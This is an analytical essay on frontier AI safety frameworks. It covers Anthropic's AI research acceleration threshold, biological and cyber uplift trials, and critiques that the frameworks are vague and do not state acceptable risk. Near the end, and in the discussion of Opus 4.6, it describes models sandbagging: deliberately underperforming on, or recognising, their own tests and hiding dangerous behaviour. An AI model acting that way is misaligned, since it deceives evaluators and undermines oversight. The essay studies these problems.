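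Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wanted fewer redactions but praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The unreleased models make it hard to argue that progress made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise continued at the same rate, though he noted that someone who looked only at public models could see it that way. Anthropic's published estimates of the speed-up had also been rising, from at least 1.5 times in one system card to about 1.7 in another. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Even well-informed outsiders can therefore be badly wrong about this threshold if they lack internal data.

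### Does a doubling come too late?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, compared METR's findings with Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold. Cotra also explains, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), why a doubling of progress is much bigger than it sounds. Her argument supports critics who think the threshold comes too late.

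Researchers mostly improve the efficiency of training methods, which is only one part of effective compute. In Anthropic's example of ninefold growth, computing power and efficiency each contribute a factor of three. To reach 81-fold growth while computing power still contributes a factor of three, efficiency must contribute a factor of 27. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, researchers must make three years' worth of improvements in one year. Cotra uses a range of two to three times, to allow for other splits and for some of the speed-up having causes other than AI.

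Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so with fixed computing power the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Making discoveries two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour. Keeping up that pace takes still more, because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner. Cotra's rough guess is that it would take a tenfold gain, as if each researcher did ten days' work in a day. Anthropic staff had informally reported a gain of about twelve times.

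The agreement between those two numbers is suggestive, but the model is very simple, and Cotra calls the result very uncertain. If the result is even roughly right, Anthropic could triple the effective labour of all its researchers without reaching its threshold. The fourfold gain that would have radically changed the Redwood author's forecasts is at the bottom of the range Cotra thinks a doubling needs. The result also makes the staff surveys look less inflated than their critics supposed, though no better designed.

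Defenders of the threshold can reply that it is meant to give warning before the danger is great. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it an "early warning threshold". METR thought it plausible that the models of 15 July had crossed it, but still agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. However, the warning is early only if enough time remains to act on it, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

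Adding a lower threshold would answer this criticism. Since February, Anthropic has written in its policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, might be sensible, but version 3.4 of the policy still has none. OpenAI's High level is an early threshold of this sort, but it triggers only stronger security, so it gives warning but does little to slow or supervise the use of AI in research.

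### The August report and the July wording

The dispute over Anthropic's August Risk Report began with a small difference between the public and private estimates of how much AI had sped up the company's research. Publicly, Anthropic wrote that the speedup was considerable but less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version that METR read gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but acknowledged that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

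METR thought that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public statement was compatible with 1.97, but a reader would reasonably have imagined a larger margin. This matters more for a threshold than for an ordinary measurement, because the decision depends on which side of the number the company is on. METR did not conclude that Anthropic had hidden a crossing. Most of the relevant researchers, at METR as well as at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by 15 July.

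The stricter wording had taken effect on 8 July, one week before that date. The timing looks suspicious because the February and April wordings did not require twice the fastest earlier rate, so Anthropic might have met one of them sooner. Whether it would have depends on rates the company has not published, as the invented figures above show. Anthropic's stated reason was that the threshold was difficult to apply, which is true, since staff with full access to the data could place the number above or below two.

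Four months later, Anthropic declared that it had met the stricter version of the threshold, relying on the reference to expected progress that it had added in April. This counts against the idea that the company changed the wording to avoid ever crossing the threshold. The July change may still have delayed the declaration, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

### The threshold Anthropic met in November

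Anthropic made the declaration in an S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the filing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it wrote that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build rather than the performance of its existing models.

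A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The model also did not seem close to replacing the whole research staff. This assessment is compatible with the next day's statement, which concerned where the company's research is heading rather than a single model.

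Acting on a forecast is sensible here. Benchmark scores show a faster trend only after staff have done the research that produced it, so a company that waits for the scores will make its safety decisions late. But a forecast gives outsiders even less to check. METR listed forecasts for future models among the material it could not share. The filing does not name the models Anthropic has in mind or specify how much acceleration it expects, or when. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so the public learned of the crossing from a warning to investors.

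Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Anthropic lists what it will do in this case, regardless of what its rivals do. It will fund and complete ambitious research projects on defending its systems against the world's best-resourced attackers. It will keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or models, and training that conflicts with its published constitution for Claude. It will also assess its models' alignment systematically, partly by studying their inner workings and partly by trying to defeat its own auditing methods. The list also includes the jailbreak-finding goal from its Roadmap, which Anthropic had already reached for chemical and biological weapons in October. Its Risk Reports must describe the progress and findings of all this work, with review by at least one qualified and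 disinterested outside party.

These are substantial tasks, but the threshold table gives no dates for them, and a company can carry them out while its research continues to accelerate. The stricter measures appear in a separate column of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. Under these recommendations, a developer should be able to argue strongly that even top-tier states could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, and that even its own chief executive could not get around the internal rules on use. It should also show that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, allowing for the possibility that an AI system has tampered with the evidence. By contrast, under the policy in force in spring 2025, Anthropic could deploy or even store a model past a threshold only with the required safeguards in place.

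The November declaration also exposes a gap in the policy's wording. Anthropic must complete a full external review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the AI research threshold. Anthropic has now said that it has met the threshold as a company, but not that any particular model has. Its promise to delay when it has a clear lead is broader, since it also applies if the company will "imminently develop" such a model, but it still depends on what rivals are doing. In the filing, Anthropic wrote that it was "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold and would publish more.

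## Disputes over biological and cyber thresholds

Biological and cyber thresholds concern misuse, so a company has to compare what a person could do with and without a model. Researchers call the difference uplift. Its size depends on who the person is and what other help is available.

A model crosses Anthropic's lower biological threshold if it could help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, make a known chemical or biological weapon. The higher threshold covers new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhD graduates could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds.

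The comparison also needs a fixed date. Without one, a company could compare each model only with the one before it, which could make every step look small while the total help from its models kept growing. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's higher threshold assumes access to the best AI models of 2023, but its lower threshold has no date.

The companies don't specify how much help a model must give to cross a threshold. OpenAI uses the word "meaningful" and Anthropic uses "significantly". Suppose a hypothetical project has two steps, and a novice has a 50 percent chance of completing the first and a 1 percent chance of completing the second. The novice then finishes 0.5 percent of the time. A model that guarantees success at the first step raises this to 1 percent, which doubles the novice's chance but adds only half a percentage point. The wording of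 the thresholds doesn't specify whether the relative or the absolute increase matters.

### How companies test for uplift

The easiest tests to run are sets of exam questions. They were reassuring while models scored below human experts, but models now score higher. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which includes images, experts scored 22.1 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3 percent. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic gave the model's score only to show the trend.

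In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. Staff with biosecurity experience from the consulting firm Deloitte questioned Claude Opus 4 and other models over three days. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in parts of the process of acquiring a biological weapon but also made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

A controlled trial comes closer to measuring uplift because it has a comparison group. Anthropic gave participants two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25 percent. Those who used Claude Sonnet 4 without its safeguards scored 42 percent (±11 points), and those who used Opus 4 scored 63 percent (±13). All participants made critical mistakes.

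### The decision to activate ASL-3

Anthropic had set a threshold for this trial of 2.8 times the comparison group's score. Opus 4 reached 2.53 times, but Anthropic still activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the model in May 2025 because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them. It released Sonnet 4, which had reached 1.70 times, under the weaker ASL-2 protections.

The margins of error help explain why Anthropic treated the two models differently. A result of 2.8 times would have meant a score of 70 percent, which is within the range around Opus 4's score (50 to 76 percent) but above the top of Sonnet 4's range (53 percent). Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy had also required it to make a case that each model was sufficiently far from the thresholds, so an uncertain result was a reason to strengthen the safeguards.

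OpenAI made a similar choice a few months later when it applied its High safeguards to GPT-5. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes the company's statement that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model met the High threshold for biology.

After taking this precaution, Anthropic had less reason to repeat the test. It now gives ASL-3 protections to any model whose general abilities match or exceed those of Opus 4, and reserves the expensive uplift trials for weaker models that might need less protection. This is a cautious way to assign safeguards, but it produces little new evidence about how dangerous the strongest models are. Anthropic says it is still very uncertain about the danger. It does not know how skilled real attackers would be, and experts disagree about the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by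 doing.

### A trial in a real laboratory

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had supported an extensive wet-lab trial, conducted in a working biology laboratory, but that the results "remain ambiguous". Karnofsky said at the time that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, more than nine months after it had activated the safeguards. Neither account names the trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest published match, a study by the research group Active Site.

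Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to ask for. Three of the five tasks modelled the core of making a virus from a known genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had made them.

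Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 percent). The AI group had a higher success rate at growing cells (68.8 versus 55.3 percent), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group also completed each of 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results in an analysis they had not planned in advance and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95 percent credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

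That interval is too wide to show whether the models gave "significant" help, since AI might have slightly reduced a novice's chances or more than doubled them. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds on the core tasks.

The result may also be a poor guide to real attacks, and the errors could go either way. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, so more practised users might have got more help. But real attackers could not count on the fully equipped laboratory that the researchers supplied, or on having some of the work simplified for them. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), by a co-author of the study, adds that four new frontier models came out during the trial.

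The trial still led several people to lower their estimates of the risk. Most specialists and experienced forecasters had expected a larger effect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* also examined what a future trial would have to find to cause serious alarm. Forecasters associated a fivefold uplift with a doubling in the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people. The top of the range in the 2025 trial was about half that uplift. This is fairly good evidence against the most alarming view of how much mid-2025 models help novices, but it provides little evidence about the models of late 2026 or about expert users.

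Other researchers reached more worrying conclusions without laboratory experiments. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested small groups of novices on written questions and computer-based tasks, and found large gains from AI. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argued that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. These findings can be compatible with the laboratory trial, because someone may get good answers and still fail at the laboratory work.

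### The grey zone

A company is in the grey zone when it cannot show whether a risk is low or high. Anthropic had wanted each threshold to trigger safeguards and to help it persuade others to act. Adding safeguards makes sense as soon as nobody can show that the risk is low. But a company that wants others to accept large burdens needs evidence that the risk is high, which may come much later or not at all.

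Moving the threshold does not solve this. Lowering it would make Anthropic act earlier but with even weaker evidence to show others, while raising it may yield stronger evidence only after people have been using a possibly dangerous model without adequate safeguards. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to expect a single threshold to come early enough for safety and late enough to persuade others. Better tests could provide persuasive evidence sooner, but the Active Site trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work, and companies release new models every few months.

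Anthropic's higher biological threshold has run into the same problem. In a separate series of trials, Opus 4.5 gave experts an uplift of 1.97 times, just below the cutoff of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Experts then judged the newer Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. Anterola and colleagues warn that the samples were small and that both results could be noise, or that the newer model may have recognised the test and deliberately underperformed.

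Until May 2026, Anthropic's higher threshold covered significant help with novel weapons to teams with moderate resources and expert support. In April, the company wrote that many models already gave such help if the wording was taken "at face value". It considered this reading too literal and said it would probably revise the text. In May, it replaced the wording with the current test of whether a model can substitute for scarce specialists. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August report, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that the new wording is narrower because it leaves out other ways a model could help.

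His objection has some merit. Anthropic later judged that its Mythos 5 model did not cross the revised threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers, which is close to the threshold wording that Anthropic had just replaced. Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, stresses how much the verdict depends on evaluations that need a lot of human work.

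The wording mattered less in practice than the dispute suggests. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*, the company launched Fable 5, a related model for wider use, with almost all biology queries blocked. So it took strong precautions without declaring that a model had crossed the higher threshold. That protects the public in the meantime, but it also means outsiders cannot predict the company's safeguards from its thresholds.

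### Which dangers get a threshold

Some critics object more to the lack of a threshold than to where one is set. When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its safety framework in 2025, it said that it would still investigate influence operations, support laws on labelling AI content and prohibit the use of its products to manipulate political views. These measures may be suitable, but none of them commits the company to hold back a model that becomes extremely persuasive. OpenAI's criteria also require harm to be immediate or impossible to remedy, so a gradual loss of trust in what people read would be hard to fit into them, even if it became very serious.

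OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to its research categories, which have no thresholds. Its reasons were that the necessary expertise is classified, that fissile material and specialised equipment are hard to get, and that it could not fully study the danger outside a classified setting. The physical barriers are a good reason to think the risk is lower, but the difficulty of studying it is a weaker one, because a large risk can also be hard to measure. OpenAI says it will consult the US government and strengthen its safeguards if a model acquires such abilities.

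Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks from its safety framework in February 2026 without giving a reason. GovAI suggests that the company may have decided these risks were unlikely to lead to a catastrophe. That is plausible given how narrowly Anthropic defines catastrophic risk, but the company should have explained why it stopped setting a threshold for nuclear weapons.

The omission of cyberattacks has drawn more criticism. Anthropic never made them a formal category. In its May 2025 policy, the company said that advanced cyber abilities could pose serious risks but that the right threshold and safeguards were "not clear at present". It kept these abilities under assessment until February 2026, when it removed the passage without settling the question. Four months later, Anthropic (2026) proposed a law that would make developers test for four kinds of catastrophic risk, including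 offensive cyber operations, for which its own policy had no threshold.

Mowshowitz understands the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough, but he finds it odd that Anthropic excludes them and thinks the company has to deal with them in practice. Anthropic does test its models' cyber abilities and act against misuse. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes cyber and influence operations, among other cases, that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. But Anthropic's policy doesn't state in advance how strong a model's cyber abilities must be before it needs stronger protection.

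### A common scale

Even when two companies cover the same danger, their thresholds can be hard to compare. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's High level describes what a model can do, such as automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google's threshold, in the September 2025 version that Anterola and colleagues examined, describes the result, additional expected harm "at severe scale". A model could therefore reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching Google's. Many of the companies' tests are also private, so outsiders cannot check whether two models that received different verdicts really differ.

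Companies with similarly worded biological thresholds have reached different conclusions about their models. The lower thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all describe help to people with limited expertise or resources. As a precaution, Anthropic treated Opus 4 as having crossed its threshold, and OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having reached its High threshold. Google judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its threshold. The models may have differed in capability, or Google may have wanted stronger evidence before declaring a crossing.

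Anterola and colleagues propose expected harm per year as a common scale for misuse. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm from each success, then subtract the harm that would occur without AI. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, succeed 2 percent of the time and cause $1 million of damage with each success. The expected harm is $20 million. If a model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 4 percent, expected harm rises to $60 million, so AI has added $40 million. If the company offers the model only to vetted customers and this cuts the added harm to a tenth, AI adds $4 million. The calculation combines what a model can do, which OpenAI asks about, with the resulting harm, which Google asks about, and it takes account of who can use the model.

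The method is useful, but its results are still very rough. Starting from global cybercrime damage of about $500 billion a year, the paper estimates that unrestricted public access to a model like Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion. To bring that below $1 billion, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of its level under public access. But actual cybercrime damage could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and many of the other inputs are the paper's own estimates. The main estimate also leaves out how AI helps defenders.

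Their proposed minimum threshold for cyberattacks is based on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, not on these dollar figures. A model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete the whole attack at least some of the time using no more than 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes). Two models released in April 2026 show what this would change.

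| | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Mythos Preview (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 2 | 6 |
| Company's own cyber threshold | High, which OpenAI said the model had reached | None |
| What the company's framework required | Safeguards before release | Nothing specific to cyberattacks |
| Proposed common threshold | Crossed | Crossed |

OpenAI added safeguards and set up a trusted-access programme for GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview did better on the test and would also have met OpenAI's definition of High, but it triggered no requirements under Anthropic's policy. The gap between the models may be smaller than it looks, since Mythos Preview completed only three attacks in ten attempts in an earlier test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The two policies would still have required different things if the scores had been equal.

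The proposed rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, to avoid relying on one lucky result. With the type of interval the paper specifies, however, one success in any number of attempts meets this condition. The rule can also miss a capable model, since one that succeeds 5 percent of the time has about a 60 percent chance of failing all ten attempts (0.95^10). More attempts or a minimum success rate would help, though people would have to agree on the rate.

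Anterola and colleagues concluded that they could not yet set a common threshold for biology. Cyber researchers can check their estimates against real attacks and realistic simulations, but there have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times. No existing test meets all three of these conditions: it covers the whole process, it is still difficult for the best models, and several groups have validated it.

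A shared threshold can also be too lenient. For AI research, the paper proposes a threshold of progress at five times the usual rate for three months, which it presents as a minimum that all three companies' wording already supports. Its reasoning is that this yields 15 months of progress in three, a gain of one year, which is the same gain as under Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress over a full year. But a company could sustain double the usual rate indefinitely without reaching five times, so it could cross Anthropic's threshold and never cross the shared one.

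### What better thresholds could fix

Anthropic could answer the complaint about cyberattacks by adding a threshold for them. Researchers already have a workable test, and OpenAI has shown that a company can set levels for cyber risk. Companies could also state the date and size of the uplift they mean, and explain why when they remove a category.

Better drafting would help less with the grey zone, but it could separate the two purposes that one threshold now serves. A company could promise safeguards once it can no longer show that a risk is low, and specify in advance the stronger evidence that would lead it to call on others to act. METR recommends something close to the first step. It wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need, and to decide beforehand which results would require those safeguards to work reliably. It also suggests large trials about twice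 a year, alongside quicker tests of each new model. This schedule only works if a company can tighten the safeguards after release, so it would not suit a model whose weights anyone can download.

Besides agreed wording, a common threshold would require outsiders to run the tests under the same conditions and inspect how well each company's safeguards limit access. They would also need some power to act on what they found. California's SB 53 allows the state to penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, but not for setting a weaker threshold than its rivals.

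## The argument that the frameworks are too vague and do not measure risk

A company can break its own framework only if the text requires something definite. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that what would count as a violation is legally unclear. Some critics think the frameworks require so little that a company would struggle to violate them. Others argue that even a precise framework would be inadequate, because a list of dangerous capabilities doesn't show how likely a disaster is.

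### What OpenAI's wording requires

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) analyses the framework's wording with affordance theory, which psychologists first developed to explain how objects make some actions easy and others hard. The paper treats the framework as such an object and examines how it affects the choices of OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or a delegate), the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee. It classes a passage as a demand or a refusal only if nobody can work around it. It classes weaker passages as requesting, encouraging or discouraging an action, and neutral ones as allowing it.

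Coggins and colleagues compared OpenAI's framework with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that sorts more than 1,600 risks into 24 categories. They found that the framework requests some testing in three categories, requests some research in three more, and only allows testing in the other 18. They found no demands. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group, decides how much money and staff the work receives, and may reject the group's advice or act without it. The board may reverse a decision, but the researchers count this as a request because nothing forces the board to act. The only passage they put in the strongest class is a refusal that protects leadership by denying the advisory group the power to "filibuster". They conclude that the framework doesn't guarantee any safety practice.

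That conclusion depends heavily on their definition of a demand. OpenAI writes that models at the High level "must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and most readers would call that a demand. Coggins and colleagues do not, partly because the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". By this standard, no voluntary policy could demand anything, and they should not have found a refusal either.

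Their findings about who decides are more informative, because OpenAI could have written those passages differently. Some of their other claims are weaker. They say OpenAI encourages the release of models with "Medium" capabilities, but OpenAI had dropped that label only because it had not affected any decisions. They also say the chief executive co-leads the board's safety committee, but they cite the 2024 announcement of the committee's formation, which is weak support for a claim about September 2025.

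### One clause in detail

OpenAI's promise about outside testing of its safeguards shows how much discretion loose wording permits. The company will work with third parties to test them if it decides that a release warrants this, and "if high quality third-party testing is available". It adds that it "may seek this out in particular" for models above the High threshold.

Suppose OpenAI builds a model that reaches High in biology. If OpenAI decides its own tests are enough, the clause requires nothing more. If it decides outside tests are warranted, it can still conclude that no available tester is good enough, since the framework sets no quality standard for testers. If testers find a way around the safeguards, the clause does not require OpenAI to publish the result or delay the release. Another passage commits the company to review its safeguards when it has reasonable evidence that they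 aren't working, but the testers have no say in the outcome. OpenAI could therefore release every future model with no outside tests of its safeguards without breaching this clause.

This is still among the better promises of its kind. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 25 percent for outside checks on safeguards against misuse, which tied for the highest score among twelve companies. OpenAI uses firmer wording elsewhere, where it requires independent security audits for models at the High level.

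The instruction to halt development at the Critical level is much stricter, but OpenAI still decides which safeguards would be adequate to end the halt. This is why the response *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* strongly emphasized that the framework does not say how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards will hold. If OpenAI had to be, say, 99 percent sure, an outsider could at least ask how it had reached that figure.

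### Having an element and having a good one

METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records whether each of twelve frameworks contains a given element. The frameworks look fairly complete by this measure. All twelve address accountability, for example, and eleven address the security of model weights. Stelling and colleagues graded the same twelve companies' frameworks on how much detail and commitment they contained, and the frameworks did much worse.

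The researchers used 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. They scored each framework on each criterion, using a seven-step scale from 0 to 100 percent. A bare mention earned 10 percent, and "we may consider" earned less than "we will". Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked it for consistency. The grades covered only the frameworks, not system cards or research papers, which vary greatly between companies.

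Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33. G42, an AI company based in the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24 percent, followed by Meta with 21 and Google DeepMind with 20. The median was 18 percent and the lowest score was Cohere's 8.

| Element | Frameworks that include it, by METR's count | Grades from Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 12 of 12 | Median of 20 percent for governance as a whole |
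| Security of model weights | 11 of 12 | From 0 to 74 percent |
| Capability thresholds | 9 of 12 | At most 50 percent for thresholds in words; eight companies at 10 percent or less for numerical ones |
| How often to test | 9 of 12 | Anthropic at 100 percent; seven companies at 10 percent or less |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 of 12 | At most 50 percent, which four companies reached |

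The framework of xAI, which makes the Grok models, shows how both results can be true. METR counts the framework as covering the security of model weights, but Stelling and colleagues gave it zero for security measures because xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards" and did not describe them.

The lowest grades were for some of the most basic parts of risk management. Nine companies scored zero on whether they had a process to find unidentified risks, and the other three scored no more than 10 percent. OpenAI had such a process in 2023, when it also wrote that its list of risks was "almost certainly not exhaustive". Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6 percent, because companies mostly described research they hoped to do. All twelve scored zero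 on whether they promised not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

Some wording also became weaker between versions. In early 2025, Google gave AI research moving at twice its 2020–2024 rate as an example of dangerous acceleration, and named three internal councils that could review its decisions. Its next version referred only to "historical rates" and an "appropriate governance function". xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues accept that a company may learn that an earlier promise was badly designed, or may simplify its public text while improving its internal practice. But neither company explained its changes, so outsiders couldn't tell whether either had happened.

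A score of 34 percent is less poor than it sounds, because the benchmark is deliberately ambitious. It adapts practices that industries such as aviation and nuclear power developed over decades. Siméon Campos, one of the graders, was also the benchmark's lead author, and their organisation, SaferAI, had helped G42 write the framework that came third. The grades measure whether a promise is present, so a company can score well for a clear threshold that is far too high, or for a promise it does not keep. xAI committed to sharing test results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that would normally contain them.

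The ranking also depends on what the graders include. Meta finished just ahead of Google DeepMind in this study, but AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do outside their frameworks, gave Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent. Anthropic's grade is for version 2.2 of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026. The study is therefore better evidence about what the documents lacked in 2025 than about which company was safest.

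### Dangerous capabilities and acceptable risk

Campos had made the argument behind many of these criteria in 2023, when the first such policies appeared. He described risk management as showing that a risk is below an acceptable level. An organisation starts by stating its risk tolerance, which is the highest probability it will accept for an outcome of a given severity. It then searches systematically for what could go wrong, estimates each risk, and adds protections until the risks are within the tolerance. If it doesn't understand a system well enough to estimate the risks, it cannot claim that the system is safe.

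Campos argued that the new policies skipped the first step. They named dangerous capabilities and matching safeguards, but did not state how much risk would remain once the safeguards were in place. One early example of a biological threshold was a model that could make most people with a life sciences degree as effective at developing a weapon as specialists with PhDs. Campos asked whether it would be acceptable if the model could do this for only 10 percent of them. Nobody can answer without knowing what chance of an attack the company would accept. Anthropic wrote in its first policy that a model at the ASL-3 level was "unlikely" to be able to survive on its own in the outside world. That could mean 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000, and if a model did survive, nobody could tell whether the company had managed the risk badly or had been unlucky.

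He also objected that the policies had no method for finding dangers outside their lists. Major nuclear accidents have often surprised the people responsible for preventing them. The engineers at Chernobyl did not think such an accident was possible, and several things failed together at Fukushima. A company that tests for each dangerous capability separately could likewise miss a danger that arises from a combination of them.

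Campos's most serious criticism concerned the risk of human extinction. He had asked forecasters and AI safety researchers around him for the annual probability that an ASL-3 model would cause it. Several answered above 1 percent, and the highest answer was 5 percent. Anthropic had already described protections for models at this level and called the approach "responsible scaling". Campos thought "catastrophic scaling" would be more accurate if the company could not rule out a 1 percent chance of extinction.

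These estimates came from an informal poll with no published method, so they are poor evidence that the true figure was near 1 percent. Campos's argument needs only the weaker claim that Anthropic could not rule that figure out, and the policy did not require the company to try. Experience since then does little to settle the figure. Anthropic has offered models under ASL-3 protections since May 2025, but even if they carried a 5 percent annual chance of extinction, there would be about a 93 percent chance of surviving the first eighteen months (0.95^1.5). Anthropic also activated those protections as a precaution, so these models may be less capable than the ones Campos had in mind.

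### The nuclear comparison

The nuclear industry has numbers of the kind Campos wanted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission specifies that reactor designs should have a theoretical core damage frequency of no more than once in 10,000 years. US utilities require once in 100,000 years, and estimates for the best plants in operation are about once in a million. At the regulator's limit, a country with 100 reactors could expect core damage about once a century. People can disagree about whether that specific rate is too high, and engineers can argue about whether a particular design meets the limit.

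In the 1970s, the nuclear industry had seen too few serious accidents to know how often they would happen, so the accident record could not settle the dispute between supporters and opponents of nuclear power. Engineers developed probabilistic risk assessment partly to address this. They break an accident down into smaller failures, such as a pump that does not start or a valve that sticks, estimate how often each occurs, and combine the estimates.

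Campos proposed something similar for AI. An independently chosen panel of forecasters and experts would estimate the annual chance that a foreign government steals a model, and then the chances of what might follow. To use invented numbers, suppose the panel estimates a 10 percent chance of theft each year, a 20 percent chance that a stolen model leaks to other groups, and a 1 percent chance that a leak leads to a catastrophic biological attack. Multiplying these gives 0.02 percent, or 1 in 5,000 a year. If the company tolerates a 1 in 10,000 risk of this kind of catastrophe, it must at least halve the risk before it proceeds, for example by halving the chance of theft. It would also have to add the risk from every other route to the same catastrophe.

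Under an if-then commitment, the company would check whether the model had crossed the biological threshold and whether the required security controls were in place. It could answer yes to both questions and still be taking twice the risk it considered acceptable, without knowing it.

### When a model can interfere with its own test

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a 2025 paper by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, reviews frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and argues that all five companies wrote as if they understood the risks much better than they did. Central to the argument is that an AI model, unlike a reactor, might try to pass its inspection. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about superhuman AI, published the paper in a series of personal views.

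Their first concern about testing is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Researchers who found a worrying behaviour in a model have sometimes also found the model trying to hide it. Testers may therefore have only a short period in which they can detect a dangerous ability, or none. A large jump in ability makes this problem worse, because the new model is more dangerous and may also be better at hiding what it can do.

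Even an honest model can have abilities that its testers don't discover. Collman and colleagues complain that companies treat test results as the full extent of a model's abilities, and they illustrate this by adding missing words to the companies' own sentences. They insert "we believe" into Anthropic's statement that its ASL-2 protections were appropriate for all its current models, and "we assess to" into Google's description of its response to models that pose severe risks. Once the uncertainty is explicit, a reader will ask how often the assessments are wrong, and none of the five frameworks provided for estimating that.

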